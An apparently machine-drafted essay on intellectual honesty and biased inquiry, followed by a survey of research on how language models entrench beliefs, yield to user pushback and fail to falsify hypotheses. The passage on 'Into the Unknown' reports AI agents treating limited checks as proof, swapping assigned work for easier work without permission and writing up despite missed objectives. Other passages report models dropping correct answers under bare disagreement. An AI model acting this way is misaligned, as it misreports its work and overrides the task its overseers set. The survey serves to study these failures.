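In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams described two basic virtues of truth, sincerity and accuracy. A sincere person says what she believes, and an accurate person makes an effort to believe what is true. Someone can have either virtue without the other. A gossip who believes every rumor he repeats is sincere but not accurate, while a spy may work carefully to learn an enemy's plans and lie to the people around him.

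Williams thought accuracy was more than reliability. A satellite can gather and send information reliably, but people also have to overcome wishful thinking, self-deception and laziness about checking. Even so, accuracy doesn't guarantee truth. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness* gives the example of someone who shouts that a bear is coming when it is an enemy in a bear suit. He is sincere and may have been as careful as anyone could be, but he is wrong.

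*Intellectual Honesty* (Miller, 2022) defines the virtue as not intentionally distorting the facts as one takes them to be, for intellectually virtuous reasons. On this definition, having false beliefs doesn't make anyone dishonest. *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, gives the example of James, whose upbringing in a cult has convinced him that the world will end in ten days. He is honest when he tells people so, but he would be dishonest if he told them it would end in one day.

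This definition's implications for people who mislead themselves are less clear. Miller and Nathan King both think honesty rules out self-deception, if self-deception is possible at all. But Byerly (2022) points out in *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency* that they treat self-deception as intentional, at least unconsciously, and that people can also misjudge their own view of a matter because they lack self-knowledge. Suppose the doctor checks unwelcome results twice and welcome ones once, and has never noticed the habit. She isn't intentionally distorting anything, so she seems to meet Miller's definition. Yet she misleads herself and her patients about what the evidence supports, so her inquiry still falls short of honesty, even if we might blame her less than we would a liar.

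Williams compared self-deception to being swindled. We try to reform swindlers, but we also teach people to be careful. He argued that if someone can deceive herself, her carelessness as the victim is at least as much at fault as her insincerity as the deceiver. The doctor can therefore guard against fooling herself without first finding out whether some part of her intends to.

Humility, roughly the recognition of one's own limits, is also different from intellectual honesty. A humble doctor might drop a sound conclusion because a famous colleague dislikes it, then write her report as though new evidence had changed her mind. A vain doctor might publish every result that counts against her theory because she can't bear for anyone else to find it first. Miller would probably deny that the vain doctor has the virtue of honesty, since her motive is wrong, but she still gives her readers an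 honest account of the evidence, which the humble doctor does not.

### Sham and fake reasoning

In an essay in Partisan Review (1997), the philosopher Susan Haack distinguished genuine inquiry from two imitations. A sham reasoner argues for a conclusion that he will not give up, while a fake reasoner argues for a conclusion because it will benefit him and doesn't care whether it is true. Suppose the miller's brother writes a pamphlet that blames the water for the disease. If nothing could convince him that his brother sold bad grain, he is a sham reasoner. If he was paid to write it and would have blamed the grain for the same fee, he is a fake reasoner, much like Frankfurt's bullshitter.

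The idea of sham reasoning comes from Peirce. As Haack (1995) reports, he predicted that if it became common, people would come to regard reasoning as "mainly decorative".

A genuine inquirer wants her conclusion to depend on the facts. Haack's example in *Epistemology* (2011) is a historian investigating whether Thomas Jefferson fathered his slave's children, who wants to conclude that Jefferson did if he did, and that he didn't if he didn't. Haack also argues that someone who already knows what he will conclude isn't really inquiring, because not knowing how things will turn out is part of what "inquire" means. That is too strict if it excludes a surgeon who double-checks which kidney to remove, since she would reconsider if a colleague disagreed. A pamphleteer arguing for a fixed conclusion would instead look for a reason to ignore anyone who disagreed with him.

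Arguing for a fixed conclusion isn't always dishonest. A defense lawyer does it, but everyone in the courtroom knows that this is her job, and another lawyer argues the other side. She would be dishonest if she presented her argument as the result of an impartial investigation.

Many real cases fall between genuine inquiry and sham, and an investigation can go wrong without anyone lying. Haack mentions a scientist whose records are so poor that he can forget the results that don't fit his hypothesis. She also discusses thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Researchers had given it to pregnant rats and seen no harm to them or their young. But the drug strongly sedated people and had no such effect on rats. The researchers devised new tests to show that the rats were slightly sedated after all, instead of asking whether rats and people differed in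 some way that mattered. Haack suggests that asking that question might have prevented the tragedy.

Haack argued in the same issue of Partisan Review that what institutions reward matters because people's motives are mixed. Universities that reward a steady flow of publications encourage scholars to hide the problems in their work, since solving them may take years. She thought much of academic life was already like this.

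### Clifford, Mill and Feynman

In an 1877 essay, the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs. Doubts about its safety make him unhappy, because refitting it would be expensive. He tells himself that it has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

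Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The owner's sincerity was no excuse, because he had acquired his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

William James objected in 1896 that people want to believe truths as well as avoid errors. Someone who cares only about avoiding errors will believe very little and miss many truths. This is a good objection to Clifford's general rule, but it doesn't help the shipowner, because he had another way to reach the truth. He could have had the ship inspected, but he avoided doing so because he feared the answer.

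John Stuart Mill, in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), argued against silencing unpopular opinions. His reasons apply equally to a person who avoids hearing such opinions. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear it come to hold the true view as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it, and may eventually forget what it means. For example, a doctor's students might learn to recite that mold causes a disease without learning how she ruled out the water. If a later outbreak did come from a well, they wouldn't know what to look for.

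Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not just from their own teachers, and should invent the best arguments they can if there are no such people. He also thought that we can rely on an opinion only because others are free to contradict it. For example, he said people couldn't trust Newton's physics as fully if nobody had been allowed to question it. Physicists later found that Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury, which they could do only because they were free to question it.

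In a 1974 speech at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman asked scientists to report everything that might make their results invalid, not only what they thought was right about them. He contrasted this with an advertisement claiming that a cooking oil didn't soak through food. The claim was true, but it left out that no oil soaks through food at the right temperature and every oil does at another.

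Feynman's demand goes beyond honesty as Miller defines it. According to Byerly, Miller thinks an honest person has to volunteer information only when silence would mislead somebody, and counts anything further as frankness. Byerly describes a more demanding trait, intellectual transparency, which is a tendency to share one's whole perspective with other inquirers to improve their understanding, including doubts, ignorance and objections one can't answer. Byerly thinks transparency can be seen as either an ideal form of honesty or a separate virtue. For a scientist, the difference between transparency and Miller's honesty is small. Her readers assume she has told them about any serious problem she knows of, so if she keeps quiet about one, she misleads them and is dishonest even by Miller's definition.

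Feynman also warned scientists that the easiest person to fool is oneself, and gave the measurement of the electron's charge as an example. Millikan's value was slightly too low because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later physicists got values that were a little higher, then a little higher still, until they settled on the right one. According to Feynman, when they got a value well above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake and found a reason to discard it, but when they got one close to his, they didn't look so hard. Even if every mistake they found was real, their published results were biased toward Millikan's value because they had looked for mistakes mainly in the results well above it.

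### What one can expect from evidence

Probability theory gives a precise way to describe an inquiry that leans to one side. Let H be a hypothesis, and let e be a possible result of investigating it, where exactly one of the results will occur. Then

P(H) = Σ P(H and e)

= Σ P(e) · P(H | e).

The first line divides the probability of H among the possible results. The second uses the definition of conditional probability. If the inquirer will adopt P(H | e) as her new credence after seeing result e, the second line is the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. So her expected future credence equals her present credence.

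The doctor's test for mold, for example, had a 66 percent chance of raising her credence from 0.6 to about 0.82 and a 34 percent chance of lowering it to about 0.18. The average is

0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18 ≈ 0.60,

which is where she started. A positive result is about twice as likely as a negative one, but a negative result would move her about twice as far. As *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a high probability of weak evidence on one side has to balance a low probability of strong evidence on the other. So the doctor can reasonably expect the test to support her theory, but she can't expect it to make her more confident on average.

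The rule applies to a person's expectations about her own credence. A colleague who already knows that mold is the cause can honestly expect the doctor's credence to rise to about 0.75, because he would give the test a 90 percent chance of being positive. But if the doctor herself expects her credence to be 0.75 after the test, it should be 0.75 already. Otherwise she must be expecting to misread the result.

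If a result would support a belief, its absence must count against the belief, at least slightly. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches in seventeenth-century Germany, described trials that ignored this. The courts treated a bad life as evidence of guilt, but also a good one, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. They took fear as a sign of a troubled conscience and calm as typical of witches. A judge who reasoned like this could have known before the trial that he would become more certain of the woman's guilt, so nothing he heard at the trial was evidence for it.

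A person can satisfy the rule and still be a bad inquirer. If the pamphleteer has a credence of 0.6 that the water is to blame and keeps it at 0.6 whatever he reads, his expected future credence equals his present one, as the rule requires. To detect this stubbornness, we have to check whether people change their credences as much as the evidence warrants.

### Rigging an inquiry without lying

Someone who wants to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do, could talk mainly to the friendly ones and avoid reading what the others write about him. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such methods could work. He suggested that a person who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

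In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow argues that nobody can knowingly conduct an inquiry biased toward a claim, meaning one that they can expect, on average, to increase the support for that claim. Jurors who have heard only the prosecutor know that she would present only facts that look bad for the defendant, so if her case is no stronger than they expected, they should keep an open mind. Similarly, someone who reads a creationist book to weaken his confidence in evolution should become more confident in evolution if the book's arguments are less impressive than he expected. Asking a loyal friend to speak up only if the news is good doesn't help either, because the friend's silence would then indicate that the news is bad.

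Salow's argument allows that people talk themselves into things by reading selectively, but he thinks this works only because they don't take into account how they selected the evidence. The dishonesty is therefore in treating a one-sided book as a fair sample of the facts, rather than in reading it.

Salow's formal proof depends on a disputed assumption, that people can always tell from their evidence what that evidence is. Some philosophers think that a person who sees a red wall in good light has conclusive evidence that it is red, while someone who sees a white wall under a red light learns only that it looks red, and can't tell that her evidence is worse. Salow points out that, on this view, she could ask a friend to paint a white wall red if her colleagues like her, and to shine a red light on it if they don't. When she looked at the wall, she would get either proof that they like her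 or no evidence at all, so she would have nothing to lose. Salow considers this absurd and concludes that those philosophers are wrong about evidence. They could answer that her scheme makes the wall untrustworthy, so that she could no longer learn its color by looking. But this dispute has little bearing on the ordinary ways people rig their own evidence, because a person who reads only one side usually knows which books he has read.

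Rigging works much better on other people, who may not know how the inquirer chose the evidence. Suppose the doctor plans to repeat her test up to five times, stop at the first positive result and report only that one. Each test has a 30 percent chance of a false positive. If mold isn't the cause and the tests' errors are independent, she still has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting a positive result to report. The table shows how confident a reader who starts at 0.6 should be, depending on what he knows.

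| What the reader knows | Credence that mold is the cause |
|---|---|
| A single test was positive | 0.82 |
| She would run up to five tests and report only a positive one, and she reported one | 0.64 |
| The first four tests were negative and the fifth was positive | 0.002 |

Her report that a test came back positive is true in all three cases. In the last case, the set of results almost refutes her theory, but she has presented those results as support for it.

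Stopping an inquiry when one likes the result doesn't always rig it, though. Salow discusses someone who plans to investigate until the evidence supports the answer he wants to degree 0.9, and then stop. If the doctor did this from her starting point of 0.6, her chance of ever reaching 0.9 would be at most 0.6/0.9, or two in three, since otherwise her average future credence would be more than 0.6. If she counts every result, her evidence justifies a credence of 0.9 when she reaches it. The plan makes her more likely to get the answer she wants, but it doesn't bias her inquiry. It becomes dishonest if she leaves out results she got along the way, or if she would have forgotten the whole investigation had it gone badly.

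### The value of tenacity

Some historians and philosophers of science have argued that scientists should often resist challenges to their theories. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally treat a result that conflicts with their basic theory as a puzzle to solve, not a refutation. He thought this helps science because it keeps scientists from being distracted by every anomaly. It also means that by the time an anomaly overturns a theory, scientists have already tried hard to reconcile the two.

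In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine seemed to refute this, because chemists kept getting a value of about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but purifying the chlorine didn't help. In the twentieth century, physicists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so chemists couldn't have separated them by their usual methods. If everyone had abandoned Prout's hypothesis after the first measurements, they would have lost an idea that was close to the truth.

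Imre Lakatos thought that scientists protect the core of a research program by adjusting its less central assumptions. A program is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that turn out to be correct, as the assumption of an unseen planet beyond Uranus did. It is degenerating if they only explain away failures after the fact. But Lakatos allowed that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program, because it may recover, as long as she doesn't deny its poor record. Even Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to try to refute their theories, came to think that they need some dogmatism, because if they give up a theory too easily, they never find out how strong it is.

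These arguments concern what scientists should work on more than what they should believe. Prout's supporters could have kept looking for an explanation of chlorine's weight while admitting that the hypothesis was probably false. A scientific community can also benefit when a few people pursue an unlikely idea, because someone will be there to develop it if it turns out to be right. A critic could reply that few people will spend twenty years on an idea they think has a 10 percent chance of being true. That may well be so, and an overconfident scientist may sometimes achieve more than a calibrated one. But her overconfidence is then useful for its effect on her work, and other people still shouldn't rely on her estimate of how likely the idea is.

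### Limited time and persistent critics

Challenging beliefs takes time, so nobody can follow Mill's advice about all of them. Williams wrote of an "investigative investment", the effort that an inquirer decides to put into getting information of a certain kind. The doctor doesn't have to study the arguments of people who think the stars cause disease before she prescribes anything. If she never looks into a question, she can often be honest by admitting that she has no informed opinion about it. Haack recommends this to laypeople when scientists in an unfamiliar field disagree.

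Lack of time can also become an excuse. The shipowner could have said he was too busy to inspect every ship. To judge whether the excuse is honest, we can ask whether he would have found the time if he had expected an inspection to save him money.

Giving way to every challenge is also a failure, because it breaks the rule about expected credence. Suppose the doctor's credence is 0.82, and she knows that the miller will protest whatever the truth is and that his protest will lower her credence to 0.7. Her expected future credence is then 0.7, not 0.82, so she is breaking the rule just as someone who rigs an inquiry does. His protest is no evidence against the mold, however often he repeats it, because he was going to protest anyway.

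An objection from an independent expert is different. Suppose a toxicologist has a 20 percent chance of objecting if mold is the cause and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. If he objects, the doctor's credence should fall from 0.82 to about 0.53. If he has examined her work and doesn't object, it should rise to about 0.95. So before she decides how much to change her credence, she should ask how likely the objection would have been if she were right. When a language model changes its answer because a user disagrees, researchers can likewise ask how likely the disagreement would have been if the original answer were right.

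Honesty thus requires the doctor to look for challenges that are more likely to succeed if she is wrong than if she is right, and to put more effort into this when more depends on her answer. She also has to check welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones, and tell others how she got them. When the new patients arrive in winter, she could ask a colleague to diagnose them without telling him what they have eaten. She should decide beforehand how many cases among people who ate only clean grain would make her doubt the mold theory, and write the number down. Then she can't decide afterward that the patients who don't fit the theory must have had something else.

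## Whether AI systems revise their beliefs and ask their own questions

Someone who weighs evidence properly can't expect it, on average, to make her more confident of her theory. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to test how language models reason. The title refers to a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. If a model's credences tend to rise when they start high and fall when they start low, their starting values predict which way they will move, a pattern called belief entrenchment.

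### Reasoning that leans toward its starting point

He and colleagues gave six models three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts, such as whether an event listed on a prediction market would happen. Some came from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned step by step. A judge model, GPT-4o, then read the reasoning and gave a probability before the first step and after each one. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

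Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε,

where b is the credence before a step, Δb is the change, and ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for an unbiased reasoner, and a positive slope indicates entrenchment.

Suppose the slope is 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 stays the same. On average, a credence of 0.7 will then rise to 0.72 after one step and to about 0.82 after five, while a credence of 0.3 will fall to about 0.18 after five. Anyone who knows the starting credence can therefore predict the average change without reading the reasoning.

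The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting and 0.103 on the contested opinions. The three exceptions all came from paper review, under a prompt that told the model to argue only for what it already believed. This is odd, since that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. He and colleagues give an average of 0.086 for paper review, but that figure leaves out the minus signs of these exceptions. With the signs included, the average is about 0.057.

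Asking models to be open-minded hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with a prompt that began "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong" and 0.075 without it. Having two copies of a model debate each other worked better in forecasting, where the slopes were scattered around zero, but in paper review it mostly made the slopes steeper.

A positive slope could mean that a model's initial view was too cautious and it rightly became more confident as it reasoned, or that its initial view was sensible and its reasoning made it too extreme. In forecasting, the setups with steeper slopes had worse Brier scores, which suggests the second explanation. Forecasts from setups with a slope near zero were slightly better than answering 50 percent every time, and those with a slope of 0.04 were worse. The study didn't establish such a link for paper review, and the contested opinions have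 no outcomes to score.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones. The least entrenched of the six was DeepSeek-R1, the only one that its developer had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. A more serious limitation is that the judge was told to give its own assessment as an outside observer, so the slope measures how the reasoning would move a reader and only indirectly what the reasoner believes. Two people who each rated about twenty questions agreed with the judge fairly well. The models also received no new evidence while they reasoned, so the study can't show how they would react to a laboratory result. A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score of zero.

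Repeating an answer can't turn up a consideration the model had missed, as reasoning might. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told small models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and recorded the exact probabilities of the options each time. The only new text was the model's own previous answers, so the probabilities should have stayed the same on average. In Llama-3.1-8B they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

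Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They showed the model a few answers it had already given to the plain question, and they trained it to make its early probabilities match its later ones. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 50 percent when the model answered repeatedly and 78 percent when it was also shown five earlier answers. But accuracy was also 78 percent when the model answered only once, so showing it earlier answers only recovered the accuracy lost through repetition.

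Calibration didn't reliably improve either. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on these questions was 0.11 for single answers, 0.20 with the five earlier answers, and 0.07 with both those answers and the training. Kim and colleagues point out that their method stabilizes a belief whether or not it is true.

### What happens when someone disagrees

Models that become surer of their views when they reason alone may still give way too easily when someone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made a model more confident in it and less likely to change it. The researchers could measure this effect because, unlike with a person, they could get a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first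 judgment. Yet the same models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, a pattern that didn't fit rational updating.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared how small, freely available models respond when a user says only that an answer is wrong and when the user also offers another answer. A bare "I think that's wrong" made correct answers unstable and almost never corrected wrong ones. The models changed their answers mainly when the user named an alternative.

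Tran studied 81 trivia questions that one model got wrong and still got wrong when asked again. Asking the model again after that corrected two of these errors, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected between 75 and 95 percent, depending on the wording. When the model could decline to answer, it declined on 94 percent of these questions, but also on 62 percent of those it had been getting right. The model could evidently distinguish questions it would get wrong from those it would get right, but not very well.

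A named alternative gives a model more information than a bare objection, so it is reasonable for it to have more effect. But the models took up plausible wrong answers as well as right ones. The results were similar when Tran gave them a sentence from a search engine instead of a user's opinion. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 percent of the stubborn errors. Sentences that didn't contain it corrected few, and they made some models abandon up to 70 percent of their correct answers. A good inquirer would have ignored these sentences, because an irrelevant sentence is not evidence against a correct answer.

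Tran's study is also a reason for caution about probes of a model's internal activations. In one model, a probe trained to distinguish correct first answers from incorrect ones gave higher readings when the model later switched to the right answer, but also when it stuck to a wrong one. The probe seemed to track whichever answer the model was keeping. The pattern didn't appear on new questions in four other models, so it may be specific to the first.

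Someone can also withdraw a reason without disputing the conclusion. If the laboratory tells the doctor that it mislabeled one of her grain samples, she should set that result aside and check whether the others still point to mold. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether ten open models could do this. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The correct answer is still B, but in other versions of the task it changes.

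The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten models. "Reasoning" means the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Should stay, with reasoning | Answer should change | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Keeping track of a story | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
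| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

In the first task, the models often dropped B along with the reason for choosing it. They had enough information to work out that B should still win, because the task stated the rule about scores. Dropping B would be easier to defend in ordinary conversation, where people who withdraw a reason often mean to cast doubt on the conclusion too.

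Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training on examples in which supporting evidence is withdrawn helped much more, though mostly on the kind of task the model had trained on. All ten models have 32 billion weights or fewer, and the leading commercial models may well do better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can change its answer when the evidence changes without working out what the evidence now supports.

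### Looking for evidence against one's own guess

In these experiments someone else supplied the challenge, but an inquirer also has to find challenges for herself. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Many guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which also fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who tests only triples that fit her guess will never find out that the guess is too narrow. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have shown her, because it fits the rule but not the guess. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

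Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested eleven models on similar games, counting a model that can run with or without reasoning as two. Each model had 45 rounds to find the rule. All eleven proposed more tests that fit their current guess than tests that didn't. Their success rates ranged from 6 to 73 percent, and models that tested against their guesses more often tended to have higher rates.

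The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had used with people. In one, they told the model to make its next triple the opposite of the last one in some respect. In the other, they told it to look for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent. That is a much clearer improvement than He and colleagues got by telling models to consider that they might be wrong. The tasks are different, but the improvement was clearer plausibly because these prompts gave the models something specific to do rather than just an attitude to adopt. However, the second prompt lowered the success rate of three of the five models that didn't reason first. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test in this way without the prompt, and the habit carried over to a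 different discovery game and to correcting mistakes in mathematics.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's experiment with words, because the original is probably in the models' training data. A model might be given a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". To discover the mistake, it has to test something that doesn't fit its guess, such as three insects. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the twelve models, finding the rule in 75 percent of games, and only 27 percent of its tests fit its current guess. For the models without extended reasoning, 66 to 82 percent of tests fit the current guess, and none of these models found the rule in more than 41 percent of games.

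But testing against one's guess isn't always the better policy. If the guess is "animals" and the rule is "mammals", a lizard fits the guess but gets the answer no, so a confirming test exposes the mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues take this point from the psychologists Klayman and Ha, and they designed their games so that the first guess is usually too narrow. Their results therefore show which models can discover that a guess is too narrow, but not which would choose the right kind of test in every situation. Thorstad uses similar considerations to defend people who question the sick about moldy grain.

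*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers inquiries that are larger and less tidy than a rule game. It examines more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific domains, with tasks such as running molecular simulations and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. In 68 percent of the written records, the agent obtained a result and then ignored it. In 53 percent it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71 percent it never updated a belief. In only 26 percent did the agent ever revise its view because of a refutation.

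These percentages need careful interpretation because a record counts against an agent even if the agent ignored only one result, and a human chemist's notebook would also contain a few ignored results. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82 percent of records, on tasks where they had a known procedure to carry out and a result may have called for no response, compared with 60 percent on tasks that required testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labeled the steps, was also one of the models under study. An agent might also use a result without writing that it did.

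But the agents were unreliable, as one would expect if they handled evidence badly. In two of the chemistry domains, the chance that four to six independent runs would all succeed was below 5 percent. When an agent does succeed in those domains, it is partly by luck, which counts against saying that it knows the answer.

Newer agents have related problems. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open research problems, researchers read 64 of the 105 submissions from nine agents. Agents accepted limited checks as proof that they had met broader requirements, and replaced the assigned work with something easier without permission. They also noticed that they had missed an objective, recorded this, and went on to write the paper instead of trying again, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one example. Reporting a shortfall is honest, but an agent that could still fix the problem has stopped inquiring too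 early.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents don't question their own results by default. A trained scientist asks of any result, even a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if she were wrong. A model can answer that question when asked, but doesn't reliably raise it. The paper concedes that people have to learn this habit too. The problem may therefore be a gap in training more than a limit on what machines can do, and the fine-tuning by Jhaveri and colleagues gives some support to this.

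Developers can also build the habit into the software around a model. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that could only plan its work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and back to new hypotheses, but it never wrote down a belief and updated it. A protocol then required it to give each hypothesis a probability and to link every change to a specific piece of evidence. This requirement resembles the doctor's decision to write down in advance what would make her doubt her theory. With the protocol in place, some hypotheses went from above 50 percent to below it, or from below to above.

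An agent could record a probability without acting on it, so it also matters whether a different probability would have led it to run a different experiment. EpiCompass, the system in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), aims to create this link by using the agent's recorded beliefs to guide what it explores next.

Ríos-García and colleagues are skeptical of such additions. In their study, the software around the model accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent. But neither of the two general-purpose tool-calling loops they compared was a protocol for recording beliefs, so their result doesn't show that such a protocol would be useless.

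### Curiosity as a reward

People gave almost all of these agents their questions. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried for decades to build machines that look for things to learn without being told what to learn. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author, started much of it.

The early idea was to reward surprise. The agent predicts what it will observe, and its reward is the size of its error. A robot with this reward soon leaves an empty corridor, because it can predict a blank wall perfectly, and heads for rooms it hasn't seen.

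This works until the robot finds a television showing static. Nobody can predict static, so the robot's prediction error stays high and it keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. It happens because the robot is rewarded for prediction error whether or not it could learn to reduce that error.

Schmidhuber's repair was to reward the reduction in error:

reward = error before learning − error after learning.

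Suppose the agent predicts the flips of a fair coin and measures its error by the Brier score. Its best forecast is 50 percent each time, which gives an error of 0.25. A reward for error would give the agent 0.25 per flip as long as it watched, while a reward for progress would give it nothing because its error never falls. If the agent instead predicts a light that blinks in a hidden pattern, its error also starts at 0.25 but falls to zero as it works out the pattern. The agent receives a total of 0.25 for its progress and then has a reason to look elsewhere.

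A related approach rewards the information that the agent expects to gain about something it is uncertain of:

expected gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | o)],

where θ is the unknown, o is the observation, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A doctor with a credence of 0.6 that mold causes a disease has about 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The mold test would leave her with about 0.68 bits on average, so it is worth about 0.29 bits. A coin flip would tell her nothing about the disease and is worth zero, however surprising it is.

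Rewarding progress is hard in practice because an agent has to estimate its progress from a few noisy observations. Amayuelas and colleagues mention WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and tests them. Rewarding plain prediction error worked best, and a version that rewarded progress did worse because its estimates of progress were poor.

Neither reward depends on whether the information is worth having. An agent could earn both by memorizing the telephone directory of a distant city, because it would gain many bits of information and make steady progress. A good inquirer would ignore the directory unless she needed to call someone.

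Amayuelas and colleagues argue that today's language-model agents explore only "stochastically", by sampling varied outputs from a fixed network, rather than out of curiosity. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves these predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because they are likely to improve its predictions, and keeps the improvement after the session's text is gone. An agent with open-ended curiosity must also choose what to predict.

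Their third condition is the important one, and it resembles the requirement that an inquirer choose her steps because they bear on her question. Their fourth condition seems too strict, because a person with severe amnesia can be curious, just as she can have beliefs.

The argument from fixed weights is also weaker than it looks, because a network whose weights never change can still use its current guess and what it has seen to choose the most informative test. GPT-5.2-Chat's frequent tests against its own guesses look rather like this. Amayuelas and colleagues partly allow for this possibility. They accept that a model may update its predictions within a session, and they hold that when a system's workings are hidden, its curiosity should be called undemonstrated rather than absent. They propose a good test, which is to offer an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its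 task and see whether it prefers the most informative one.

### Tests of curiosity in language models

Benchmarks of curiosity have mostly measured whether models can ask good questions when told to, which is easier than asking them unprompted. In *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a2+b2=c2?*, Javaji and Zhu (2025) showed models 1,988 statements about science and general knowledge and told them to ask what a curious person would ask on first seeing each one. Some of the statements were deliberately false, so a good question might challenge them. Javaji and Zhu scored the questions for qualities such as relevance and coherence, and Phi-2, a very small model, did as well as GPT-4 or better.

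But someone can write good questions without wanting the answers, as a teacher can when writing an exam on photosynthesis. Phi-2's result is less surprising if the test measures skill at writing questions, which a small model can learn from text. A better test of curiosity would let the model look up the answers with some effort, then check whether it did so and whether its next question depended on what it found.

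*Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure curiosity in people, and compared the models' answers about themselves with their behavior. The preprint, *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), lists information seeking and thrill seeking among the dimensions of curiosity. A model's report that it enjoys risks is weak evidence by itself, because the model was trained on many people's descriptions of themselves, so its behavior matters more.

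Wang and colleagues conclude that models can behave in ways that resemble human curiosity, but that this behavior doesn't reflect an intrinsic trait. They found that telling models to imitate the strategies of curious people improved their performance on some tasks. These strategies can therefore be useful to a system whether or not it is intrinsically curious.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) looked at the questions that models ask users in real conversations. In a study with people, reflective and exploratory questions encouraged users to stay curious. But these questions may have served the user's inquiry rather than the model's. If a chatbot asks "What made you interested in volcanoes?" and would continue the same way whatever the user said, it hasn't inquired into anything.

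### Choosing the problem

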